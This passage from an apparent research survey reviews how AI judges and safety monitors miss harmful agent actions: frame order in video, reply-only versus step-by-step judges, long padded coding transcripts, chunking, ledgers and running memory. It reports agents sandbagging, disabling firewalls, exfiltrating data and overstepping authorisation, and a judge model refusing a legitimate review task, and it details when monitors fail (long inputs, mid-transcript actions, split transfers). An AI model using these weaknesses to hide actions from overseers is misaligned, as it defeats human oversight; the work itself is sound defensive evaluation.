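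A second model can help to tell the explanations apart. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on one set of clips slightly, from 0.245 to 0.251 out of 1. Specialised video models without a language component did much worse when their frames were shuffled. The frame order therefore contained useful information that Qwen2.5-VL was not using. Cao and colleagues' judge comes from the same model family as Qwen2.5-VL.

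A safety judge's high score on a general video benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it can detect sequence harm. An evaluator could instead test the judge on pairs of clips that show the same frames in different orders, where people agree that only one order is harmful.

### Where models lose the order

Many video judges pass the output of an encoder to a language model through a connector. Order can disappear at any of these stages.

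Cao and colleagues tested X-CLIP, an encoder that measures how well a video matches a text, on 168 real clips of people in motion. Its average similarity score was 0.2429 with the frames in order and 0.2430 after shuffling. The AUC for telling ordered clips from shuffled ones was 0.499, so a moderator relying on these scores could not have told a coherent action from a scrambled one. The test covered only six types of action, and many everyday actions are recognisable from a single frame.

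Encoders can learn to use frame order when the training task requires it. In *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) trained models to find the video that matches a description such as "throwing something against something". The descriptions did not name the objects, so the models had to recognise the action. One model that processes the frames together ranked a correct video first for 78.7% of descriptions. This fell to 59.3% when the researchers shuffled the frames and to 36.0% when they reversed them.

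A model that averaged the frames, and so could not use their order, scored 51.9%. The first model scored lower than that on reversed clips, presumably because a reversed clip often shows the opposite action and the model matched it to the wrong description. When the descriptions did name the objects, shuffling lowered its score only from 48.1% to 44.4%. On another benchmark, where most descriptions concern appearance, processing the frames together improved on averaging by less than one point. A model trained mainly on such descriptions would gain little from learning frame order.

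Frame order is easy to overlook because frames from the same clip have very similar encodings. Oyama and colleagues found this similarity and measured that only about 30% of the signal differs from frame to frame. When they gave the frame-comparison layer only these differences, a related model's score on the action descriptions rose from 75.3% to 82.2%.

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, looked for the stage at which order disappears. They used a benchmark by Matta and colleagues in which the task is to tell whether a short clip is playing forward or backward. People are correct 89.2% of the time. Han and colleagues trained a small classifier on each encoder's output to test the encoders alone.

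The classifier scored 49.5% to 50.7%, no better than guessing, with encoders that process frames mainly one at a time. It scored 81.1% to 88.8% with three encoders that combine information across frames. One of those three, InternVideo2, also has a version trained further to match its output to text, and the classifier scored only 49.5% with that version.

Despite these results, the output of frame-by-frame encoders may still be useful for judging order. The classifier pooled that output by attention, which, as proved earlier, ignores order unless the encoder marks each frame's position. *RESUME* (2026) compared ways of reading fixed frame encodings. With eight frames per clip, a method that treated all positions alike never changed its answer when a clip was reversed, while two simple methods that used position changed theirs on 80% and 86% of clips. The individual encodings therefore contained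 enough information to distinguish the two directions, but symmetric pooling discarded it.

A video-language model can also fail a test that its encoder passes. One model built on InternVideo2 scored 50.0% on the forward-or-backward test, even after Han and colleagues trained it on the task. Its connector compresses the video into a fixed set of tokens. Accuracy rose to as much as 95.1% when the researchers switched to a connector that kept the moments of the video separate and used the version of the encoder without text training. Their best model reached 98.1%, well above the human score.

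General-purpose models still scored far below humans in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.9%, the best result among the models that Matta and colleagues tested. Their benchmark leaves out repetitive motions that look natural both forward and backward, so ambiguous clips do not explain the gap.

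## Experiments that give a judge one step, a few steps or only the final answer

Researchers can test whether a video judge uses the order of frames by rearranging them. With text, they have more often varied how much the judge reads, from a single step or the final answer up to the whole record. The results are easiest to interpret when researchers know what went wrong in each run and at which step, which they can ensure by planting the fault themselves.

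### Faults planted in a support desk's runs

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk for refund requests. A script plays the agent. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. The script never breaks the procedure, so its runs are clean. A program makes one change to a clean run and replays it, producing a run with a known fault at a known step. The original run is the faulty run's *clean parent*. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

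The first judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B, read only the request and the agent's final reply. Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge's input for each run with one of these faults was identical to its input for the clean parent, and it could not have detected the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, because it would have flagged the same replies in the clean parents.

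*Paired discrimination* corrects for this by subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean parents from its flag rate on the faulty runs. In one fault, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs with this fault, a recall of 34%, but also 17 of their 50 clean parents, so paired discrimination is zero. In another, the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented promise to its reply. The judge flagged 25 of those 50 runs and 17 of their parents, so paired discrimination is 50% − 34%, or 16 percentage points.

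A second judge used the same model but read every step, with instructions to check each one. It flagged no clean runs, so its paired discrimination equals its recall.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Recall, reply only | Paired discrimination, reply only | Recall, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
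| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the request | Yes | 100% | 66 points | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 points | 18% |

The reply-only judge flagged 33% of all clean runs, but 68% of clean runs that ended in a refund. An agent can refund the wrong amount, or skip the check before a refund, only when it makes a refund, so these two faults occur in the runs the judge was most likely to flag anyway. Subtracting the overall 33% false positive rate from the judge's recall on these faults would have overstated its detection by more than 40 points.

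Recall also changed for reasons unrelated to the runs. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero. Paired discrimination also helps identify judges that flag almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, read every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero.

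### Seeing the steps and checking them

The reply-only judge's failures on the four hidden faults were coverage misses. Given the missing steps, the same model flagged all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, though, the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

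Because the two judges had different instructions as well as different inputs, Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. Telling the reply-only judge to check each step did not help it detect the hidden faults. Another judge read every step but was told to flag a run only if the reply gave it a reason to. Its paired discrimination was 69 points, compared with 100 for the judge that checked each step. It caught all 100 runs where the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 lookups of an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. The rest were reading misses, probably because its instructions directed it elsewhere.

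The judge read every step but did not check the reply against them. It caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those were the same sentence, an apology that offered a voucher. It caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appears in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found each one correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. A majority vote over three samples from the same model did no better, because in most of the missed runs none of the three samples flagged the promise.

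Real mistakes may be easier to see in the reply than these planted ones. Mohammadi used Qwen2.5-14B as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all because the agent stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. Of the 47 runs that the checker passed, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge flagged 4. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the checker cannot recognise two of the six fault types. The 60 runs are too few to show how often real faults leave the reply unchanged.

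### One step, three steps or the whole record

Some violations are made up of steps that are each acceptable alone. In 2025, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested monitors on 50 harmful agent tasks, each divided into parts that looked harmless. The best monitor judged the user's intent correctly 86% of the time. Monitors did much worse with the parts than with the original harmful instruction, and more capable models were not reliably better monitors.

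He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compared judges that read different amounts of a run. They built 248 runs, averaging about eight steps, from desktop tasks, questions about company accounts and queries to a hospital database. In 81 of the runs, the agent drifts from what the user authorised. It might review far more of a computer's configuration than the requested fix needs, or export patient records the query did not call for. In another 87, which the researchers call "pseudo-consistency", the agent stays close to the task but leaves gaps, relies on weak evidence or carries on after finishing. The other 80 runs are harmless.

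They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty). The scores below are averages over three models and the three task types.

| Judge | What it reads | F1, drift | F1, pseudo-consistency | Harmless runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | One step | 28.6% | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | Three steps | 32.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor | The whole record | 29.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
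| MAS-Shield | One step and up to six earlier ones | 66.0% | 67.9% | 3.4% |
| RGE, the researchers' own monitor | Each step, with the task and the run so far | 86.2% | 34.3% | 99.1% |

The first three judges did about equally well however much of the run they read. They raised few false alarms, so F1 scores of around 30% mean that each caught roughly a fifth of the drifting runs. MAS-Shield flagged nearly all the harmless runs, and its higher scores are about what a judge would get by flagging every run.

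This is weak evidence about the effect of window length. The whole-record judge was a different system from the other two, with its own prompt. All three also judged whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe, while the labels measure whether the agent was still doing what the user had asked. As in Mohammadi's experiment, a judge can have the evidence and miss the fault because it was instructed to look for something else.

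RGE compares the run with the request. A language model describes each step in fixed categories, and a formula then estimates how far the agent has departed from its authorised role, goal and evidence. To test whether RGE uses the request, He and colleagues paired unchanged harmless runs with requests from different tasks. RGE gave the mismatched version the higher score in nearly every comparison, with an AUC of at least 0.96 for each type of task. Its lead over the other judges is probably inflated, though, because the same researchers built the test runs around the three qualities that RGE measures.

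In one run, the user asks for the volume to be turned up to the maximum, and the agent finishes at step 4 but goes on with plausible confirmation steps. None of these is suspicious enough to trigger RGE's single-step alarm, but the small deviations add up, and their total passes the threshold by step 6. A judge that reads only step 6 cannot know that the agent had already finished. If a judge reads every step separately and still misses the problem, the miss is a structure loss.

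Even a judge that sees the run so far may not be able to tell whether extra work was needed. With GPT-4o as its language model, RGE caught 30 of the 31 pseudo-consistent runs in the desktop tasks, but only 1 of 26 in the accounting tasks and 1 of 30 in the hospital tasks. The desktop usually shows when a task is complete. In the other two settings, the agent mostly reads documents or data, and an unnecessary second check looks much like a careful one.

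He and colleagues also tried nine measures of how suspicious a single step looks, each with three models, on runs in which an intruder uses only a computer's ordinary tools. The best of the 27 combinations had an AUC of 0.73. When a model scored each run for role, goal and evidence, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. The two approaches differ in what they measure as well as in how much of the run they cover, so some of the improvement must come from asking a better question.

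### Violations missed in a full transcript

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge more evidence than it had in any of the experiments above and still found many misses. Of the benchmark's 300 agent tasks, 86 have fixed safety rules. Each rule forbids an action unless some condition holds. For example, the agent must not email a person unless the task authorised it to contact them. A program checks the rules against the agent's tool calls and the logs of the services it used.

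The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript, including every tool call, and the grading program's source code, and asked it to find the same violations. On runs from five models, it missed 12 (44%) of the 27 safety violations that the rules had caught. Two people reviewed the evidence without knowing which system had flagged each case, and the final human verdict confirmed all 12. In some, the agent had taken an irreversible step before getting confirmation, and in others it had made an unauthorised transaction. When the test covered 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations (39%).

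The judge missed these violations even though the forbidden tool call was in the transcript and the rule was in the grading code. If it had lacked evidence, the service logs should have helped. But when Ye and colleagues added the full logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and wrongly flagged 2 of 50 clean runs, after flagging none before. They conclude that the judge could read a rule but did not reliably apply it across a long record, and that it sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. Their paper describes the 44% as a failure of "trajectory-opaque" evaluation, which is misleading because this judge read the whole trajectory.

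The 44% applies only to violations that a fixed rule can express, and the benchmark doesn't count any others. Rules can also miss whole types of fault. In Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, a set of eight rules caught every case of four fault types and none of the other two. The two it missed were repeated order lookups, which the step-checking judge caught every time, and invented promises, which the judge also mostly missed.

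### Harm that builds up over a chat

Over many messages, a user can become dependent on a chatbot, or the chatbot can reinforce a user's delusion. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that in such cases a judge may be unable to flag any single output as harmful.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored the same chats as a whole and by turn (one user message and the reply). A language model played users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania and tried to draw nine chatbots into harmful responses, which produced 810 chats with a median of eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn for risks such as validating false beliefs or encouraging dependence, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole chat. The average of a chat's turn scores correlated with its whole-chat score at 0.87.

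For these chats, turn scores carry most of the information in whole-chat scores. But part of the correlation probably comes from large differences between chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, the safest chatbot averaged 1.02 and the next safest 3.02. Both methods could easily separate those two and still rank a single chatbot's chats differently. The chats also had at most ten turns, so they cannot show what happens over weeks.

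An average of turn scores also ignores order, so it cannot distinguish a chat that is getting worse from one that is recovering. Weilnhammer and colleagues found both patterns among their chats. Overall, concerning behaviour increased as the chats went on, so a judge that reads only the opening would underestimate it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations chosen because the first turn was clean and the first violation came later, so an evaluator who scored only the first reply would have passed all of them.

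The share of conversations with a problem can be much larger than the share of turns with one. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, had five people label 114 real conversations with the companion chatbots Character.AI and Replika. The labelers looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgment about one's own feelings. These behaviours appeared in 9.8% of the users' turns, but 63.2% of the conversations had at least one such turn. Counting a conversation if any of its turns shows a behaviour is a form of max-pooling, so longer conversations are more likely to be counted.

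It also flags many people who show no sign of harm. The annotators found harm, such as distress or dependency, in 12 of the 114 conversations, while 72 contained an overreliance behaviour. If each of those 72 counted as a warning, at most one warning in six would correspond to harm the annotators could see. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to recurring patterns rather than isolated signs. They base this on a close reading of the 12 harmful cases and did not test whether requiring repetition would predict harm better.

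The researchers also tested how well language models detect the behaviours in single turns, given up to five turns of context on either side. At least one set-up met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The detectors missed every case of the two rarest, which were telling the chatbot that one has no need to talk to others (only five cases) and returning to it compulsively (only one). One in five turns in the test contained the target behaviour, far more than in real chats, so a larger share of the detectors' flags would be false alarms in real chats.

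*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot turns from 705 conversations and found that a risky behaviour was about 4 to 7 times as likely as usual if it had appeared in the previous turn. Reinforcing the user's attachment was the most persistent behaviour. Some of this clustering may reflect differences between conversations, since a chat with a lonely user could contain such replies throughout without one leading to the next. The researchers consider a single detection insufficient evidence of psychological harm and suggest monitoring how detections accumulate.

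Those conversations came from *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark that cuts real chats into overlapping windows of 20 messages. *DelusionEval* used GPT-5.1 to score the windows and prioritised those that relied little on earlier conversation. This makes each window understandable by itself but tends to exclude delusions recognisable only from a longer history. A judge could therefore do well on these windows and still miss such delusions.

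A few turns of context may be enough to label what one message does. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, relabelled a fifth of its dialogues with 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns of context. The main findings held at every length, including that the chatbots probed less over time. This check covered overall trends, which can stay the same even if many individual labels change.

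*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) had GPT-5-mini score each reply without the earlier conversation, so that a chatbot's previous behaviour would not influence the score for its latest reply. The judge instead received a description of the user's situation and of how the scenario was expected to end. This is a reasonable way to test single replies, but a judge of real chats has no such description. Without the history, it also cannot detect when the chatbot keeps repeating the same reassurance.

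Earlier turns can also change what a message means. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that harm often came from sustained reinforcement, and that some of the chats it studied seemed to begin as role-play or fiction before the user came to believe the story. A judge that reads only the opening of such a chat sees only fiction, and a judge that reads only a late message may not be able to tell whether the user still sees the story as fiction.

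## Experiments that lengthen the transcript a judge reads in full

A judge that reads the whole transcript can't have a coverage miss, but the judge in *Claw-Eval* received every tool call and still missed about 40% of the violations. That result doesn't show whether length caused the misses, because long runs also tend to involve harder tasks and subtler faults. To isolate length, researchers add harmless activity around a known harmful action without changing the action itself. Any new misses are reading misses, because the evidence is still in the input. If recall falls, the added material must be responsible, either because it makes the transcript longer or because it moves the action to a different position.

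*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) used this design on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words. Models became less accurate as the input grew, though unevenly. Two later studies applied the design to judges of agent runs, and another to the small models that filter chatbot messages.

### Coding sessions padded with harmless work

*Classifier Context Rot* reports that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while benchmarks for monitors rarely include any above 100,000. Its researchers built longer transcripts from harmless sessions that one of them had run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one test, they attached an obviously harmful command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address, to one of the agent's tool calls. In the other, they joined harmless sessions to MonitorBench transcripts of subtler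 attacks, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall.

Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a true-or-false question like the one Anthropic uses for its offline monitoring. They missed the dangerous actions in the MonitorBench transcripts 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first as they did in the original versions. In the other test, none of the three caught every obvious command once the transcript was long.

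The range from 2 to 30 is a poor guide to how many actions each model missed. A miss rate can grow thirtyfold only if it starts at 3.3% or less, so the judge with that increase must have missed very few actions on short transcripts. A judge whose miss rate rose thirtyfold, from 1% to 30%, would still miss fewer actions than one whose rate doubled from 30% to 60%.

The false positive rates are also imprecise. The researchers adjusted the question for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the rate more exactly. One model may therefore look better than another only because it flags more readily. Comparing the same model at two lengths is safer, since the question stays the same. Even then, a true-or-false answer can't show whether the judge missed the action or became more reluctant to flag anything.

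### Position and reasoning

All the models missed harmful commands most often in the middle of a transcript. The effect was strongest without *extended reasoning*, the text some models write for themselves before answering. When the researchers put 500,000 tokens before a MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the attacks. Its detection rate fell far less with extended reasoning.

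The answer format may have widened this difference. The judge had to put its verdict on the first line, so without extended reasoning it had to decide before writing any analysis. A judge that could list suspicious steps first might do better than 5% even without extended reasoning.

A larger reasoning budget usually raised recall further. However, Opus 4.6 did not use the extra budget, and GPT-5.4 did not benefit from it on the MonitorBench transcripts preceded by harmless work. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from material in their input, found a similar pattern outside judging. More reasoning often made little difference on inputs under 4,000 tokens but helped more of the models on longer ones.

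### Reminders, training and repeated checks

The models could identify a planted command if the transcript stopped right after it, so the researchers tried inserting a reminder after every tool call, telling the judge to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped with obvious commands but not with MonitorBench attacks that had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side, perhaps because recognising those attacks takes more than a reminder to look.

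Training also gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on 65,000-token transcripts containing planted one-line harmful commands. It became much better at finding planted commands but showed no statistically significant improvement on the padded MonitorBench transcripts. They also trained it on computer-generated records, such as a company's spending log with rules about who needed approval. This helped slightly with planted commands but made the model worse on MonitorBench, and adding more varied logs did not fix this. The model had probably learned to notice commands that looked out of place. An evaluator who tested it only on planted commands would have concluded that training had largely fixed the weakness.

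Repeated checking worked better. The judge reads everything up to one action and gives a verdict, then does the same at later actions, so each action is near the end of the input in at least one check. The researchers also ran only some of these checks, as Anthropic does, and found that detection improved as checks became more frequent.

Spacing out the checks greatly reduces how much the judge reads. In the 200-step run from the first section, checking after every step means reading 35 million tokens, while checking after every 20th step means reading about 1.9 million. With checks every 20 steps, an average of about 10 steps, or 17,000 tokens, follow a harmful action before the next check. That is far fewer than the 100,000 tokens that followed the attacks in the position test.

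Checking a run repeatedly reduces only the text the judge reads after the action. A late check still includes everything before the action, and the judges missed more MonitorBench attacks even when all the padding came before the attack. Each check also adds another chance of a false alarm, as each chunk does when a transcript is split, although checks that reread mostly the same text are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

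### Length, dilution and position in smaller judges

Adding harmless text lengthens the input and reduces the proportion of it that is harmful. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated these effects in guard models, which are small language models trained to label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. They tested 13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. They surrounded short labelled examples from existing safety benchmarks with Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words.

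Average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest, which is only about 44,000 tokens. In a second version, Chen and colleagues lengthened the input with copies of the harmful example, so the harm was not diluted, and recall fell only from 85% to 68%. They conclude that dilution causes most of the drop. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because the copies also give the judge many chances to notice the harm and place it throughout the input.

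The averages combine very different results. WildGuard's recall dropped from 86% to almost zero, PolyGuard's from 92% to 50%, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's only from 84% to 69%. Part of WildGuard's drop came from unusable outputs, which the researchers counted as wrong. At the greatest length, 40% of its outputs were unusable.

Four configurations gave unusable answers to more than 6% of the longest inputs. In the other 11, recall fell by 50 percentage points on average, and the false positive rate fell by about 8 points. Llama Guard 3, for example, went from flagging 66% of harmful inputs and 8% of harmless ones to flagging 14.5% and just under 2%. These judges had become more reluctant to flag anything, so a lower threshold for long inputs might recover part of the lost recall.

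The researchers then measured attention in six of the models. Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces its verdict, and the weights add up to 1. From the shortest inputs to the longest, the total weight on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3 to 5, and the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. In inputs of 8,000 words or more, hiding the harmless text raised recall from 48% to 70%, so the models could recognise many of the harms they had missed.

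Attention seems to be part of the cause. Multiplying the attention weight on the harmful text by eight in the 5% of attention components that best picked it out raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen components had no effect. This method requires knowing where the harm is. Sharpening the focus of the selected components doesn't require that, and it raised the average F1 score on the main test from 65% to 76% with little extra computation.

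Recall also depended on position. In 256-word inputs, recall for harmful prompts was 7 points higher at the start or end than in the middle, and in 16,384-word inputs it was 31 points higher. But the middle was not always the worst place. At the greatest length, recall for prompts at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%, and for harmful replies the end was no better than the middle. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a short, unpadded prompt in which moving the words "credit card details" can reverse a guard model's verdict.

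Wikipedia articles are an odd setting for a harmful request, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the six models with other harmless text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, recall fell by 41 points with real conversations, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese text.

### When harmless runs look more suspicious

Guard models mostly err toward "safe" as harmless text accumulates. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports the same tendency. Adding harmless documents to the input reduced false alarms but also masked unsafe content. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for judges of agent runs. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones.

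The runs come from a test environment in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what the user owes to friends, and sends the payments. Yang and colleagues planted one of four violations in each harmful run and made a matching harmless run without it. They lengthened the runs by inserting irrelevant email and file searches. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, read each run in full and scored it from 1 to 5.

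The main measure is the *suspicion gap*,

Δ = mean score of harmful runs − mean score of harmless runs.

If harmful runs average 3.8 and harmless ones 2.1, the gap is 1.7. A gap of zero means the scores do not separate the two groups on average, and a negative gap means the judge gives the harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to about zero in runs longer than 50,000 tokens.

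A small gap can come from high scores for harmless runs or low scores for harmful ones, and a judge with a small gap can still be useful. If every harmful run scored 3.2 and every harmless one 3.0, the gap would be only 0.2, but a threshold of 3.1 would separate them perfectly and the AUC would be 1. An evaluator should therefore look at both the gap and the AUC.

Length may not explain the whole collapse, because the longer runs also contained much more artificial material. The table gives the share of tokens that came from inserted events.

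| Planted violation | 20,000–30,000 tokens | 30,000–40,000 tokens | Over 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an address one letter away from the right one | 10% | 47% | 58% |
| Payment to the wrong person for a named role | 2% | 47% | 53% |
| One prohibited transfer split into several smaller ones | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Payment from a budget the user had excluded | 36% | 48% | 53% |

For the first two violations, the inserted share jumps at 30,000 tokens, which is also where the researchers report that monitors began to fail. The inserted searches could also look suspicious. Under the judge's scoring guide, "information gathering that serves no apparent purpose" scores 4 out of 5, although the same prompt includes a rule that looking at available information is never suspicious. A judge that followed the scoring guide would score a harmless run higher after the researchers added pointless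 searches, whatever the run's length.

The split transfers are better evidence about length, since inserted material stayed below about 10% throughout. Sonnet 4.5's gap collapsed there too. These transfers are a sequence harm, because the judge has to add up payments scattered through the run. With the wrong recipients and the excluded budgets, the gap was small at every length, so the judge had trouble with those violations even in short runs.

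Some judges gave no verdict. When the transcript contained split transfers, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess it in every run up to 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. An evaluator who drops refusals from the results would overestimate how much of this harm the judge covers.

### Recording the facts before judging them

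Yang and colleagues propose *ledger-based monitoring*. A model first reads the whole transcript and fills in a short form, the ledger, with the facts relevant to one kind of violation. For a payment to a named role, the ledger records the role, the person the files list in that role, and the person the agent paid. A separate judge then reads only the ledger and gives a score from 1 to 5.

With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 for most violations in runs longer than 50,000 tokens. All seven models improved on the excluded budgets, but the results were uneven. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations, although the paper's summary says the method restored calibration in every model.

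The comparison does not show that splitting the task caused the improvement. The ordinary monitor received one general prompt about suspicious behaviour, whereas the ledger had a separate prompt for each violation that specified exactly what to check. Specific instructions can help a lot on their own. In *The Oversight Gap*, monitors read short exchanges in which an assistant sometimes gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. Adding one sentence that asked whether the answer was the right kind for the question raised the monitors' average balanced accuracy from 59% to 84%. To measure what the ledger adds, an evaluator would have to give the ordinary monitor the same specific instructions.

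The two stages also overlap. For three of the four violations, the ledger ends with "pass" or "fail", and the second judge's instructions tie a fail to a score of at least 4, so most of the judging has happened before the second judge reads anything. The ledger for split transfers only lists and counts the payments, without a verdict. Its neutral wording prevented refusals, but in some cases the second judge missed the list's significance and gave it a low score. Because that judge receives an extract, it can lose context like any other judge that sees part of a run. A ledger also covers only violations that somebody has written a form for.

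### Padded transcripts and naturally long ones

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) argues that padding may itself disturb a model, so it compares texts at their natural lengths instead. But its short texts, which average 1,000 tokens, come from a different reading test than its long ones, which average 95,000, so the questions change along with the length.

*DeFA* (2026) also uses natural lengths, in a task closer to judging, where a model must find the exact step at which a failed agent run went wrong. With GLM-5.2, the paper's method found the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Longer runs give the model more steps to choose from and may contain harder faults, so length alone may not explain the drop. Padding is still a cleaner test of length, provided the added text resembles what the judge will see in use and doesn't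 look suspicious.

*Classifier Context Rot* meets that condition fairly well because its padding is real coding work, although it comes from one person's sessions. Its main gap is that every planted action occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and the researchers expect that harms spread over many steps could be even harder to detect. The split transfers in *Paranoid Monitors* also suggest this, but they come from one simulated banking task.

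Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the drop to 5% and the 2-to-30-fold increase are not reliable estimates for current judges. A judge's results on short transcripts cannot replace a new test on long ones. In *The Oversight Gap*, the seven monitors' scores on short sessions did not predict which two would lose up to 39 points of accuracy on long sessions.

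## Comparisons of chunks, summaries and extracts of the same transcript

Harmless text around a harm can make a judge miss it, so shortening a transcript might raise recall even though it leaves evidence out. In the earlier notation, shortening lowers c, the chance that the evidence reaches the judge, and may raise q, the chance that the judge recognises it. Several studies have tested which effect is larger by giving judges the same runs in different forms.

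### Chunks scored one at a time

A small 2026 project compared a judge that read whole transcripts with the same judge reading them in chunks. The 553 transcripts came from MALT, METR's collection of agent runs, and none was longer than 150,000 tokens. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them. The other 260 came from MALT's category for sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could. The team removed the opening message, which in most of the sandbagging runs told the agent to sandbag.

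The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each transcript for deception from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. In the chunked version, it scored every block of 20 consecutive messages, and the transcript received the highest of those scores.

| Behaviour | Whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | About 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | About 86% |
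| Refusing the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | A small share |
| Reasoning about needless aspects of the task | None (both methods missed all 53 cases) |
| Giving up with resources left | None (both methods missed all 17 cases) |

These figures are shares of the refusals that the whole-transcript judge missed, not recall. In transcripts of about 55,000 tokens, for instance, that judge caught roughly half of the refusals. If chunking recovered 45% of the rest, its recall at that length would be about 73%.

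The whole-transcript judge had received every message, so it had overlooked harms in its input in the cases that chunking recovered. Chunking also gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, but here the chunked judge's only errors were misses. It raised no false alarms in 293 harmless transcripts, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1%. Chunking is therefore unlikely to have caught more cases merely because the judge had more attempts.

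The team suspects that chunking helped where the deception was concentrated in one part of the run, but did not measure this. In the two categories that neither method caught, both gave scores near zero, so a lower threshold would not have helped. A judge may rate giving up early as reasonable if its input doesn't show how much time or money the agent had left.

The project took 30 hours, in a sprint organised by BlueDot Impact. It tested one small judge, one chunk size and one type of misbehaviour, which the agents had mostly been told to produce. Some of that misbehaviour was hardly harmful, since the agents that solved only part of a problem had been told to leave the rest for the user to learn from. A stronger judge might miss less when reading a transcript, which would leave less for chunking to recover.

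The test also provides little evidence about what chunking loses, because the team did not separately analyze deception spread over distant messages. With chunks of 20 messages, the two steps that exposed the shop's customer addresses would fall in different chunks, so the judge would never see them together. A cut can even separate a tool call from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) argues that such cuts distort judgments of a run's quality. Its method looks for a safe place to cut, forces a cut only when a chunk reaches a maximum length, and carries a memory from one chunk to the next.

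### A running memory instead of the transcript

A judge can also work entirely from notes that a model updates as the run goes on. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, describe a system of this kind, which they first called MAGE and later renamed ShadowMem. Before each action, a memory model updates the notes:

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁),

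where mₜ₋₁ is the previous version of the notes and sₜ₋₁ is the step the agent has just finished. The judge then reads only the new notes and the action the agent wants to take, and approves or blocks it.

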